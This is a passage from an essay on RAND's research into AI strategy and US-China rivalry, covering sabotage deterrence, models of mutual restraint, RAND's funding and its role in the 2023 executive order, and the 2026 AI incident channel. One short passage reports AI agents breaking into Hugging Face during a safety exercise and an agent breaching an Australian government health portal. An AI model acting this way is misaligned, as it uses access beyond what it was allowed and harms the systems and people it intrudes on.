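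The comparison with protected bombers is imperfect, however. Like a sheltered bomber, a sheltered data center can preserve a country's ability to retaliate if its AI is needed for defense, but it also keeps training the AI that the rival fears. In the example, suppose hardening lowers s from 0.6 to 0.3 but also convinces China that the American program is more likely to succeed, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8. Attacking now would then prevent an expected loss of 24, which again exceeds the cost of 20.

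Frelinger and Mueller could answer that the second part of their strategy deals with this. If each country can cope with the other's AI-enabled weapons, falling behind for a while is less frightening, which lowers D for both. But an American program of this kind would mainly reassure Americans. To be reassured, China would have to protect itself or believe American promises. The anonymous review makes the related point that Beijing might see American hardening as preparation for a confrontation.

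The review finds a contradiction in the strategy's approach to intelligence. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they want a new center to spot dangerous military uses of AI early enough to counter them. If the center misses a new weapon, the United States loses time developing a defense, which could be serious, but a government following MAIM that misjudges a rival's progress may start an unnecessary war.

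### If one side pulls away

The review's most important objection is that self-improving AI might make resilience worthless. Unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI might design a better version of itself, which could design a better one still. Protected data centers and a capable response agency might not help a country whose rival's AI was improving faster every month.

A simplified example, not taken from these works, shows why it matters whether progress accelerates. Country A is six months ahead of country B on the same path. If AI capability doubles every year, A is always about 1.4 times as capable as B. If instead the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, A completes its fifth doubling after a little more than 23 months. B has not quite completed its second by then, so A is about nine times as capable, and the gap is still widening. B still reaches each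 level six months after A, but by then A may have used its lead to do something that B can't undo.

According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a first mover would gain so much, because organizations may be slow to use AGI, its benefits may spread gradually, and fast followers may catch up. Mazarr, who gives similar reasons in more detail, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Biology and strategic decisions may be too complex for intelligence alone to produce quick results. Scientific discoveries need testing and manufacturing takes time, so a lead in AI may take years to become a lead in power.

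These are good reasons to doubt that a country with AI nine times as capable would be nine times as powerful. Its lead could still be dangerous, because some uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, do not require building factories first. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for telling a temporary lead from one that reinforces itself, and allows that AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that make a lead self-reinforcing.

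The objection is therefore strong against relying on resilience alone, but weaker against investing in it as a precaution. If progress accelerates this sharply, MAIM would probably fail too, because governments would have only weeks to recognize the danger and agree on an attack. A sprint might succeed, but only for the country that won it. If progress is slower, a country that invested in resilience is better off in a crisis and can still compete.

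### When rivals could hold back

Rideout does not try to change the pace of AI development. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), which RAND funded itself, Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon examine when two states racing toward AGI could both hold back and continue to do so. Each might prefer mutual restraint, but neither can directly observe whether the other is holding back.

The model has two stages. In the first, each of two states decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. In the second, the states choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to comply with the restraint, race openly or cheat in secret. Oversight comes first because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to others that it is complying.

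A simplified example, which is not Sytsma and Moon's, shows why the later periods matter. Suppose that cheating once gains a state 10. The other state detects it with probability 0.5 and then imposes a cost of 4 in every later period until AGI arrives. If q is the chance of detection, c the cost per period, and d the chance that the contest continues from one period to the next, then

expected cost of cheating = q × c × d / (1 − d)

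The last part of the formula, d / (1 − d), is the number of further periods the state can expect.

| Chance the contest continues each period | Further periods expected | Expected cost of cheating | Result, if cheating gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 18 | Restraint holds |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | Restraint fails |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 | Restraint fails |

Oversight matters when AGI seems far away. If d is 0.9 but the chance of detection is only 0.2, the expected loss from cheating falls from 18 to 7.2, which makes cheating worthwhile. When AGI seems close, oversight is no longer enough. With d at 0.6, even certain detection would raise the expected loss only to 6, so a state might as well race openly.

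Sytsma and Moon reach the same general conclusion, that verification loses its deterrent effect as AGI appears imminent. Only measures that affect what happens after AGI arrives might then still deter cheating. In the example, two states might agree to share the benefits of AGI and to deny a proven cheater its share, worth 16. With even odds of detection, this raises the expected loss from cheating from 3 to 11, just enough to outweigh a gain of 10. The example does not consider that a cheater who reaches AGI first may no longer need the share or fear the punishment.

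Fear of catastrophe also partly deters a state that thinks its own cheating might cause a disaster that would harm it too. But it does little to deter a state that cheats to reach AGI first and believes it can do so safely, so Sytsma and Moon conclude that deterring such a state requires detection.

Restraint can fail even when both states would prefer it. A state that doubts its rival will make its industry visible has little reason to pay for oversight of its own, so neither can prove its restraint. Sytsma and Moon suggest registers of computing power, licenses, facility audits and incident reports. They also want verification methods that reveal as little secret information as possible. Such methods might have made the test ban easier for the Soviet Union to accept, since it feared that inspectors would spy.

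One recommendation closely resembles Schelling's story about partners with separate padlocks. A state might help pay for its rival's oversight, through technical assistance or shared monitoring, because restraint depends on whichever state finds transparency more costly.

Like Schelling's model, theirs identifies conditions without showing whether the world meets them. Nobody knows the gain from cheating or the chance of detection, and governments may disagree widely about how close AGI is. The finding about timing is still useful because it doesn't depend on exact numbers. It suggests that governments should build oversight early, when they feel the least need for it.

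### Promises and shared dangers

Mazarr comes closer to proposing a bargain with China than Frelinger and Mueller do. His proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", has four elements. First, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and the United States would use new AI capabilities with restraint so that others did not fear subjugation. Second, the United States would collect much better intelligence on AI, including on accidents and misuse. Third, it would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Fourth, and most important, it would make society as a whole more resilient through better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, disaster recovery and work on keeping AI under control.

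Mazarr admits that there is too little trust between the two countries for promises alone to solve the problem. He sees them as a basis for further steps, such as cooperation to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) cites a modest precedent, the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

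Mazarr's plan depends mostly on resilience, because a promise not to attack is easy to make and easy to break in a crisis. The promise might still be valuable if it stopped officials from treating sabotage as routine. The plan doesn't require either country to slow its AI development. Sytsma and Moon instead model restraint in the development itself, which is harder to verify.

Philip Root is less hopeful about cooperation than Mazarr. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the first game, the economy would grow most if both countries cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever its rival does. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse.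 An earlier RAND model also suggested that incentives would continue to favor speeding up.

Root's last version includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of AI to other groups, and AI that does not do what its makers intend. These dangers could make cooperation worthwhile. The table gives another simplified example, which is not Root's. It shows one government's payoff, and the rival faces the same choices. In the last two columns, each government that chooses sabotage adds a shared risk that lowers both governments' payoffs by 2 on average.

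| Government's choice | Rival cooperates, no shared risk | Rival sabotages, no shared risk | Rival cooperates, shared risk | Rival sabotages, shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Sabotage | 4 | 1 | 2 | −3 |

Without the shared risk, sabotage is always better by 1, so both governments choose it and get 1 each instead of 3. With the shared risk, cooperation is always better by 1. But if the risk added by each saboteur lowered payoffs by only 0.5, sabotage would still be the better choice. The shared risk therefore deters sabotage only if it is large enough and governments believe in it.

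Root seems to disagree with Sytsma and Moon about repeated play, which worsens the competition in Root's model but can sustain restraint in theirs. The results may be compatible, because future punishment deters cheating only if the future is long enough and the prize for an early breakthrough is not too large. In a game with wonder weapons, that prize is very large.

In the Perry World House and RAND volume, contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to be distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets.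 The plan would control less than a treaty limiting AI itself, and a state that wanted to hide a military system would have a reason not to mark it.

### Which proposals are restraint

MAIM is the hardest proposal to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to show restraint by not bidding for dominance, but each country would enforce this by preparing to wreck the other's AI projects, a capability much like counterforce. A country could also use that capability to protect its own lead by sabotaging a rival that was merely catching up.

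| Proposal | What both rivals would hold back | What one country could do alone | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | A bid for AI dominance, under threat of sabotage | Prepare to sabotage its rival | Restraint as the aim, advantage as the means |
| AGI Rideout | Nothing | Protect its AI and prepare countermeasures | Mainly a unilateral stability measure |
| Sytsma and Moon's conditions | Racing and secret cheating | Build oversight of its own AI industry | Restraint |
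| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | Attacks on each other's AI | Strengthen its society and keep up in AI | Restraint on attacks, with unilateral stability measures and some advantage |
| Root's last model | Sabotage and the spread of dangerous AI | Little, since the gains come from cooperation | Restraint, if the shared danger is large enough |
| Vaynman and Volpe's cartel | Military AI that looks civilian | Mark its own military AI | Restraint |

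Like the basing study's recommendations, Rideout is something the United States could adopt without China's agreement. But its countermeasures could also be used as weapons, so whether it is stabilizing will depend partly on which ones the United States builds. A system that disables Chinese drones as they attack lowers the reward for aggression, while one that can disable them on the ground might encourage an American first strike.

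RAND's analysts also argue for resilience on purely competitive grounds. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes AI competition as a marathon as well as a sprint. Accidents, misuse and disruption reduce what a country gains from AI, so managing these risks well can be a strategic advantage. An American official who cared only about beating China could therefore want much of the protection that Frelinger and Mueller recommend for avoiding a war.

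## Who pays for AI restraint research and who adopts it

The Air Force paid for the basing study and for Hoffman's work on counterforce, and its chief of staff had to approve the audiences for Kaufmann's briefing. RAND itself started *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, in which Sytsma and Moon modeled mutual restraint, and paid for it with operating income, unrestricted gifts and money from its long-term investment fund. Gifts from RAND's supporters also paid for Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), which compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Analysts funded this way can present their conclusions without a general's approval.

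### Where the money comes from

RAND as a whole still gets most of its income from government work. The table shows its income for the years ending in September 2024 and 2025, from RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

| Source of income | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and grants | $426 million | $426 million |
| Contributions | $33 million | $97 million |
| Investments | $49 million | $30 million |
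| Total, including other income | $511 million | $556 million |

Federal agencies supplied 92 percent of RAND's American contract and grant income in 2025. But contributions almost tripled in a year, to 17 percent of RAND's total income. Donors restricted about $72 million of the contributions to a particular purpose or period, so most of this money came with more conditions than the gifts behind Sytsma and Moon's study. These figures cover all of RAND's research, including health and education, and do not show how much went to AI.

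In the 1960s Frank Stanton wanted RAND to keep a year's running costs in reserve in case a study offended the military or Congress. RAND now has about eight months' worth, counting investments its board could release. It is better able to survive angering a sponsor than it was then, though losing most of its federal contracts would still be a disaster.

RAND lists Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving among the philanthropic supporters of its Global and Emerging Risks division, which includes the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. Tallinn co-founded Skype and has long warned about advanced AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for a training program in technology policy and a research fund. It gave another $10.5 million that October, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology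 Initiatives*. It added $2.5 million in 2024. It also gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. With another $2.5 million in May 2025, the five gifts total $27 million. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decided how to spend each gift.

These donors have less power over RAND than the Air Force had, because they cannot classify its reports or keep its analysts away from officials. They can still influence what it studies. Open Philanthropy made these gifts as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, and a donor who fears an AI catastrophe has reason to want RAND to study restraint, much as the Air Force had reason to want it to study counterforce. RAND also has some say in how the gifts are used. Matheny used part of the 2025 gift for a new center on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

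RAND could also come to depend on a few philanthropists. In September 2025, one donor accounted for about 68 percent of the money pledged to RAND but not yet paid.

### The executive order of 2023

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Its fourth section required companies developing powerful general-purpose models with possible dangerous uses to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Days before the signing, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped draft the order. That December Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for the fourth section.

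The report drew attention to RAND's donors. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) linked the order's reporting requirements to Open Philanthropy and its main backer, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" by recommending key provisions rather than just helping the administration with its own priorities. Liberty Nation, a conservative website, repeated the charge.

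RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share its work. He said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions.

Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Matheny a hostile letter the following September. He argued that the order would protect established AI companies and that RAND was too close to them. The letter contains some errors. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and his wife, although Moskovitz had also invested in the AI company Anthropic. Cruz also wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but Matheny had left the trust in December 2023.

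Cruz's best evidence was that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee. But Alstott testified on September 19, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. The White House had probably settled much of the order by then, so the match may mean only that Alstott knew what was coming. The dates also weaken the charge about money. Open Philanthropy made its larger 2023 gift in the same month as the order, too late to pay for much of the drafting, although the April gift could have helped.

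Even so, RAND's influence on the order is better documented than its influence on most Cold War decisions, because its staff reportedly supplied text for it. Hiday's reply is reasonable, since officials could reject the drafts, but it doesn't answer the concern that a funder with strong views on AI risk helped pay an organization that wrote rules reflecting those views.

The order was closer to the domestic oversight that Sytsma and Moon later treated as a first step toward restraint than to restraint itself, because it made no demands on China and did not require American companies to slow down. In April 2024 two RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider more permanent legislation. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, so RAND's clearest success in AI policy lasted less than fifteen months.

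### What the government wants to know

RAND still runs research centers for the Air Force, the Army and the secretary of defense, and it receives several times more money from the federal government than from gifts. Some of its leaders previously held government jobs dealing with military AI or rivalry with China. Jim Mitre, for example, helped the Pentagon set up its Chief Digital and AI Office before he joined RAND.

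In a May 2025 interview with RAND, Mitre recommended giving advanced AI to the people who would use it, so that cyber operators, for example, can experiment with the best available models and learn how these models might change attack and defense. This recommendation is mainly about gaining an advantage, although a country that understands AI-assisted attacks can also defend itself better.

Mitre was wary of both a national sprint to AGI and a pause. He thought an effort like the Manhattan Project made sense if the only aim was to keep the American lead, but it might push China to race. A moratorium would address the danger of uncontrollable AI, but it might let China get ahead and even weaponize the technology. He thought a sensible strategy should not focus on any single danger.

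RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) applied this approach to five national security problems that AGI might create. It found reasons for the two countries to cooperate on all five, but also reasons to compete on three, namely powerful new weapons, broad shifts in power and instability. The other two were AI that helps non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and AI that acts on its own, where the immediate threat would come from someone or something other than the rival government. Weapon accidents were easier to deal with than missile numbers during the Cold War for much the same reason.

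Matan Chorev, who directs the division, came to RAND from the State Department's policy planning staff. He said in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that the division takes much of its inspiration from RAND's founding era, when analysts had to develop strategies, doctrines and capabilities for a world policymakers had not faced before. That era produced both the survivable force and Hoffman's thermonuclear land mine, so it is a precedent for ideas about gaining an advantage as well as ideas about stability.

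### Caution as a way to win

Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* shows how an analyst can recommend caution to a government that mainly wants to win. The pentathlon is five races that other RAND researchers had described. In four of them, countries compete to develop AGI, use AI throughout their economies, dominate the global AI market, and gain military and intelligence power from AI. In the fifth, they try to avoid a race to the bottom on safety that ends in disaster.

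Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in complex systems with closely connected parts, failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, so some accidents are inevitable whatever safety devices the operators install. Jackson expects the same from AI agents, which act quickly and on their own inside systems that are already complicated. He therefore thinks a country should try to maximize the benefits of AI minus the harm from such accidents.

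A slower country could win on this measure, as some invented figures show. Suppose that AI is worth 100 a year to any country that uses it. The first country starts two years early but loses 40 a year to accidents. The second manages risk better and loses only 20. Four years after the first country starts, it has gained 240 and the second has gained 160. After eight years both have gained 480, and from then on the second is ahead.

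But the second country catches up only if the first stays careless. If the first also reduces its losses to 20 after four years, the second never catches up. The first country might use its early lead to gain something permanent, such as control of the most profitable markets. Jackson claims only that careful countries could overtake early leaders in some plausible futures, which seems right.

Jackson's argument resembles Schelling and Halperin's claim that good arms control and good military policy have the same aim. Officials can accept either argument without changing their goals, but the two have a similar weakness. A country that wants to maximize its own net benefits has little reason to prevent accidents that would mostly harm others, and no reason to be careful when taking a risk would benefit it more. Jackson recognizes that AI incidents could spread across firms and infrastructure,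 but resilience would protect a country from its neighbors' mistakes without making those neighbors more careful.

The competitive framing also favors some kinds of caution over others. Jackson writes that a lasting strategy depends less on how companies develop models than on how people deploy them and how well society can recover from failures. This account leaves out slower development, which would be the hardest measure to justify as a way of winning a race.

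### Executives and the call to slow down

In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's dire prediction made headlines, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development to "pace the frontier", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Some Democrats in Congress wanted to pass AI safeguards before the coming recess. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that rushing regulations into law would make the US lose the AI race to China. Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that whoever wins AI wins.

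Defense analysts do not seem to have led this campaign. CBS News spoke to analysts from the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It also cited scholars in Singapore and Beijing and an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, but nobody from RAND. A reporter's choice of experts is weak evidence about who has influence, but RAND's publications also suggest this. Frelinger and Mueller had said their strategy was not meant to restrict the pace of AI, and Mitre had warned about the risks of a moratorium. Sytsma and Moon studied how restraint could work, which is different from calling for it.

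In the Cold War, people who designed weapons were often among the strongest opponents of arms limits. John Foster, the director of Livermore, fought even the limited test ban. In 2026, some of the people in charge of building AI were asking for a slower pace. They had good information about what the technology could do, and they could slow their own work without waiting for a treaty. But they had commercial interests. Rules that suited their companies might be hard for smaller competitors to meet, as Cruz had complained about the 2023 order. A company that slowed down alone would also risk losing customers to its competitors, so an executive could sincerely want a slower pace and still keep developing AI as fast as possible.

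Their proposals also combined restraint with advantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", so that they would have room to go more slowly. China's Foreign Ministry objected to such "narratives of threat". Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment explained that Beijing saw calls for a slower pace as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. This reaction was predictable, since Kosygin had reason to be suspicious of a missile freeze in 1967 because it would have preserved an American lead.

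Other analysts looked for steps that didn't require a bargain. Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces AI risks for its own security, whatever the other does. Such steps would be unilateral stability measures if they also made the other country less fearful. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI thought a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to approach China, and preferred smaller projects such as sharing good practice in cybersecurity.

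RAND's influence is easier to see in the language of the debate. Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, wrote in February 2026 that the United States and China faced a prisoner's dilemma: both would be safer if they showed restraint, but each speeds up for fear of the other. RAND's researchers developed that thought experiment in the 1950s, and a RAND newsletter has used it to explain the race to AGI. The idea is now part of ordinary political vocabulary, so Capri could have used it without reading any of RAND's work on AI.

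### An incident channel with China

On September 24, 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. The American announcement used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese one used "AI". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

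Recent accidents may have made the channel seem more urgent to both governments, as the Cuban missile crisis did for the hotline set up in 1963. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an agent breached a Chinese ministry in the same way, China might mistake it for an American attack.

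Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Too low a threshold would bury important warnings among trivial ones, while too high a threshold might delay a warning until after the damage. Triolo's first condition is close to Sytsma and Moon's finding that domestic oversight must come before restraint. The United States took a step toward such oversight with the 2023 order but later revoked the order.

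Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the aims of the dialogue before the next summit. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the two sides would try to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for warnings. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before the summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

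Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his description is accurate, this goes well beyond the November 2024 agreement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a computer's list in a few seconds, and neither government can easily check what happens in the other's command posts.

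RAND researchers had suggested something similar in August 2025, when they wrote that the two countries might build on the 2024 agreement by looking for ways to reduce the risk of military AI causing accidental escalation. The suggestion came early enough to have had some influence. But the governments had reached the 2024 agreement themselves, and the next step was fairly obvious, so officials could easily have thought of it without RAND. The only evidence of RAND's influence is this resemblance, which is much weaker than the evidence about the 2023 order.

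RAND's connections may also have been less useful here than they were in the 1960s. The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, and the officials who explained it worked for the American Treasury and the Chinese commerce ministry, while RAND's closest relationships are with the armed services and the Pentagon.

The governments agreed to communicate and made a promise about military decisions, but they accepted no limit on AI development. The United States tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Kennedy's government similarly agreed to a hotline while building hundreds of missiles.

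Xi spoke in Shenzhen of building a relationship of strategic stability, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He seems to have meant steady relations in general, whereas Schelling and Wohlstetter used "stability" much more narrowly.

### Whether a few experts could do it again

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, is more hopeful about what experts can achieve. He draws two lessons from nuclear history. The first is that arms races are not inevitable, since governments have sometimes slowed, redirected or avoided them. The second is that a small, well-organized community of experts can start arms control and help limit the buildup of military AI. The second lesson resembles Adler's account of the ABM Treaty and is open to the same doubt about whether governments had other reasons to act. But Maas needs to show only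 that experts can help start arms control, and Iklé's early work on weapon locks is a reasonable example.

In 2022, Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, drew a warning from the same period. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed the United States to build an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would get one first, but the German project never came close. Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND later feared a missile gap that did not exist. In both cases, intelligent and well-meaning people helped speed up a race that their rival was hardly running. Belfield advises people who worry about AI to find out whether they are in a race before they act as though they are.

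Maas and Belfield could both be right. A small group that officials trust can spread a mistaken fear as easily as a good idea, and RAND did some of each. The comparison with the missile gap is imperfect, because China does have a serious AI industry. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel there that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. But a strong industry does not prove that China's government is making a bid for dominance through AGI. Belfield's warning applies to the belief that it is, which is also the belief that might persuade an American president to approve a sprint or an act of sabotage.

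A more basic problem for Maas is that private companies hold much of the important knowledge about AI. Wohlstetter's team could learn where SAC kept its bombers and how much warning they would get, because the Air Force was its client. Analysts who want to know what an unreleased model can do, or how close a company is to a breakthrough, depend on what the company chooses to tell them. Mitre thinks people in the technology world are a little out of their depth on national security, while many people in national security do not know where the technology is going. RAND can help bring the two groups together, but none of its clients can order the companies to open their files the way the Air Force could open its own.

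Vermeer cites Maas on the value of expert communities and adds that the most important technologies need some cooperation between government and business. He finds that physical things are much easier to govern than knowledge. He thinks a broad international system like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI if dangerous systems continue to need huge resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes widely accessible, he thinks the governance of genetic engineering may be a better model.

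Genetic engineering also offers a closer parallel to the executives' call for a slower pace. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and scientists largely complied until they agreed on safety rules in 1975. Most of them worked at universities and relied on public grants, so governments could enforce the rules by threatening to withdraw funding. AI companies have private investors, and their competitors may not stop, since neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to make them.
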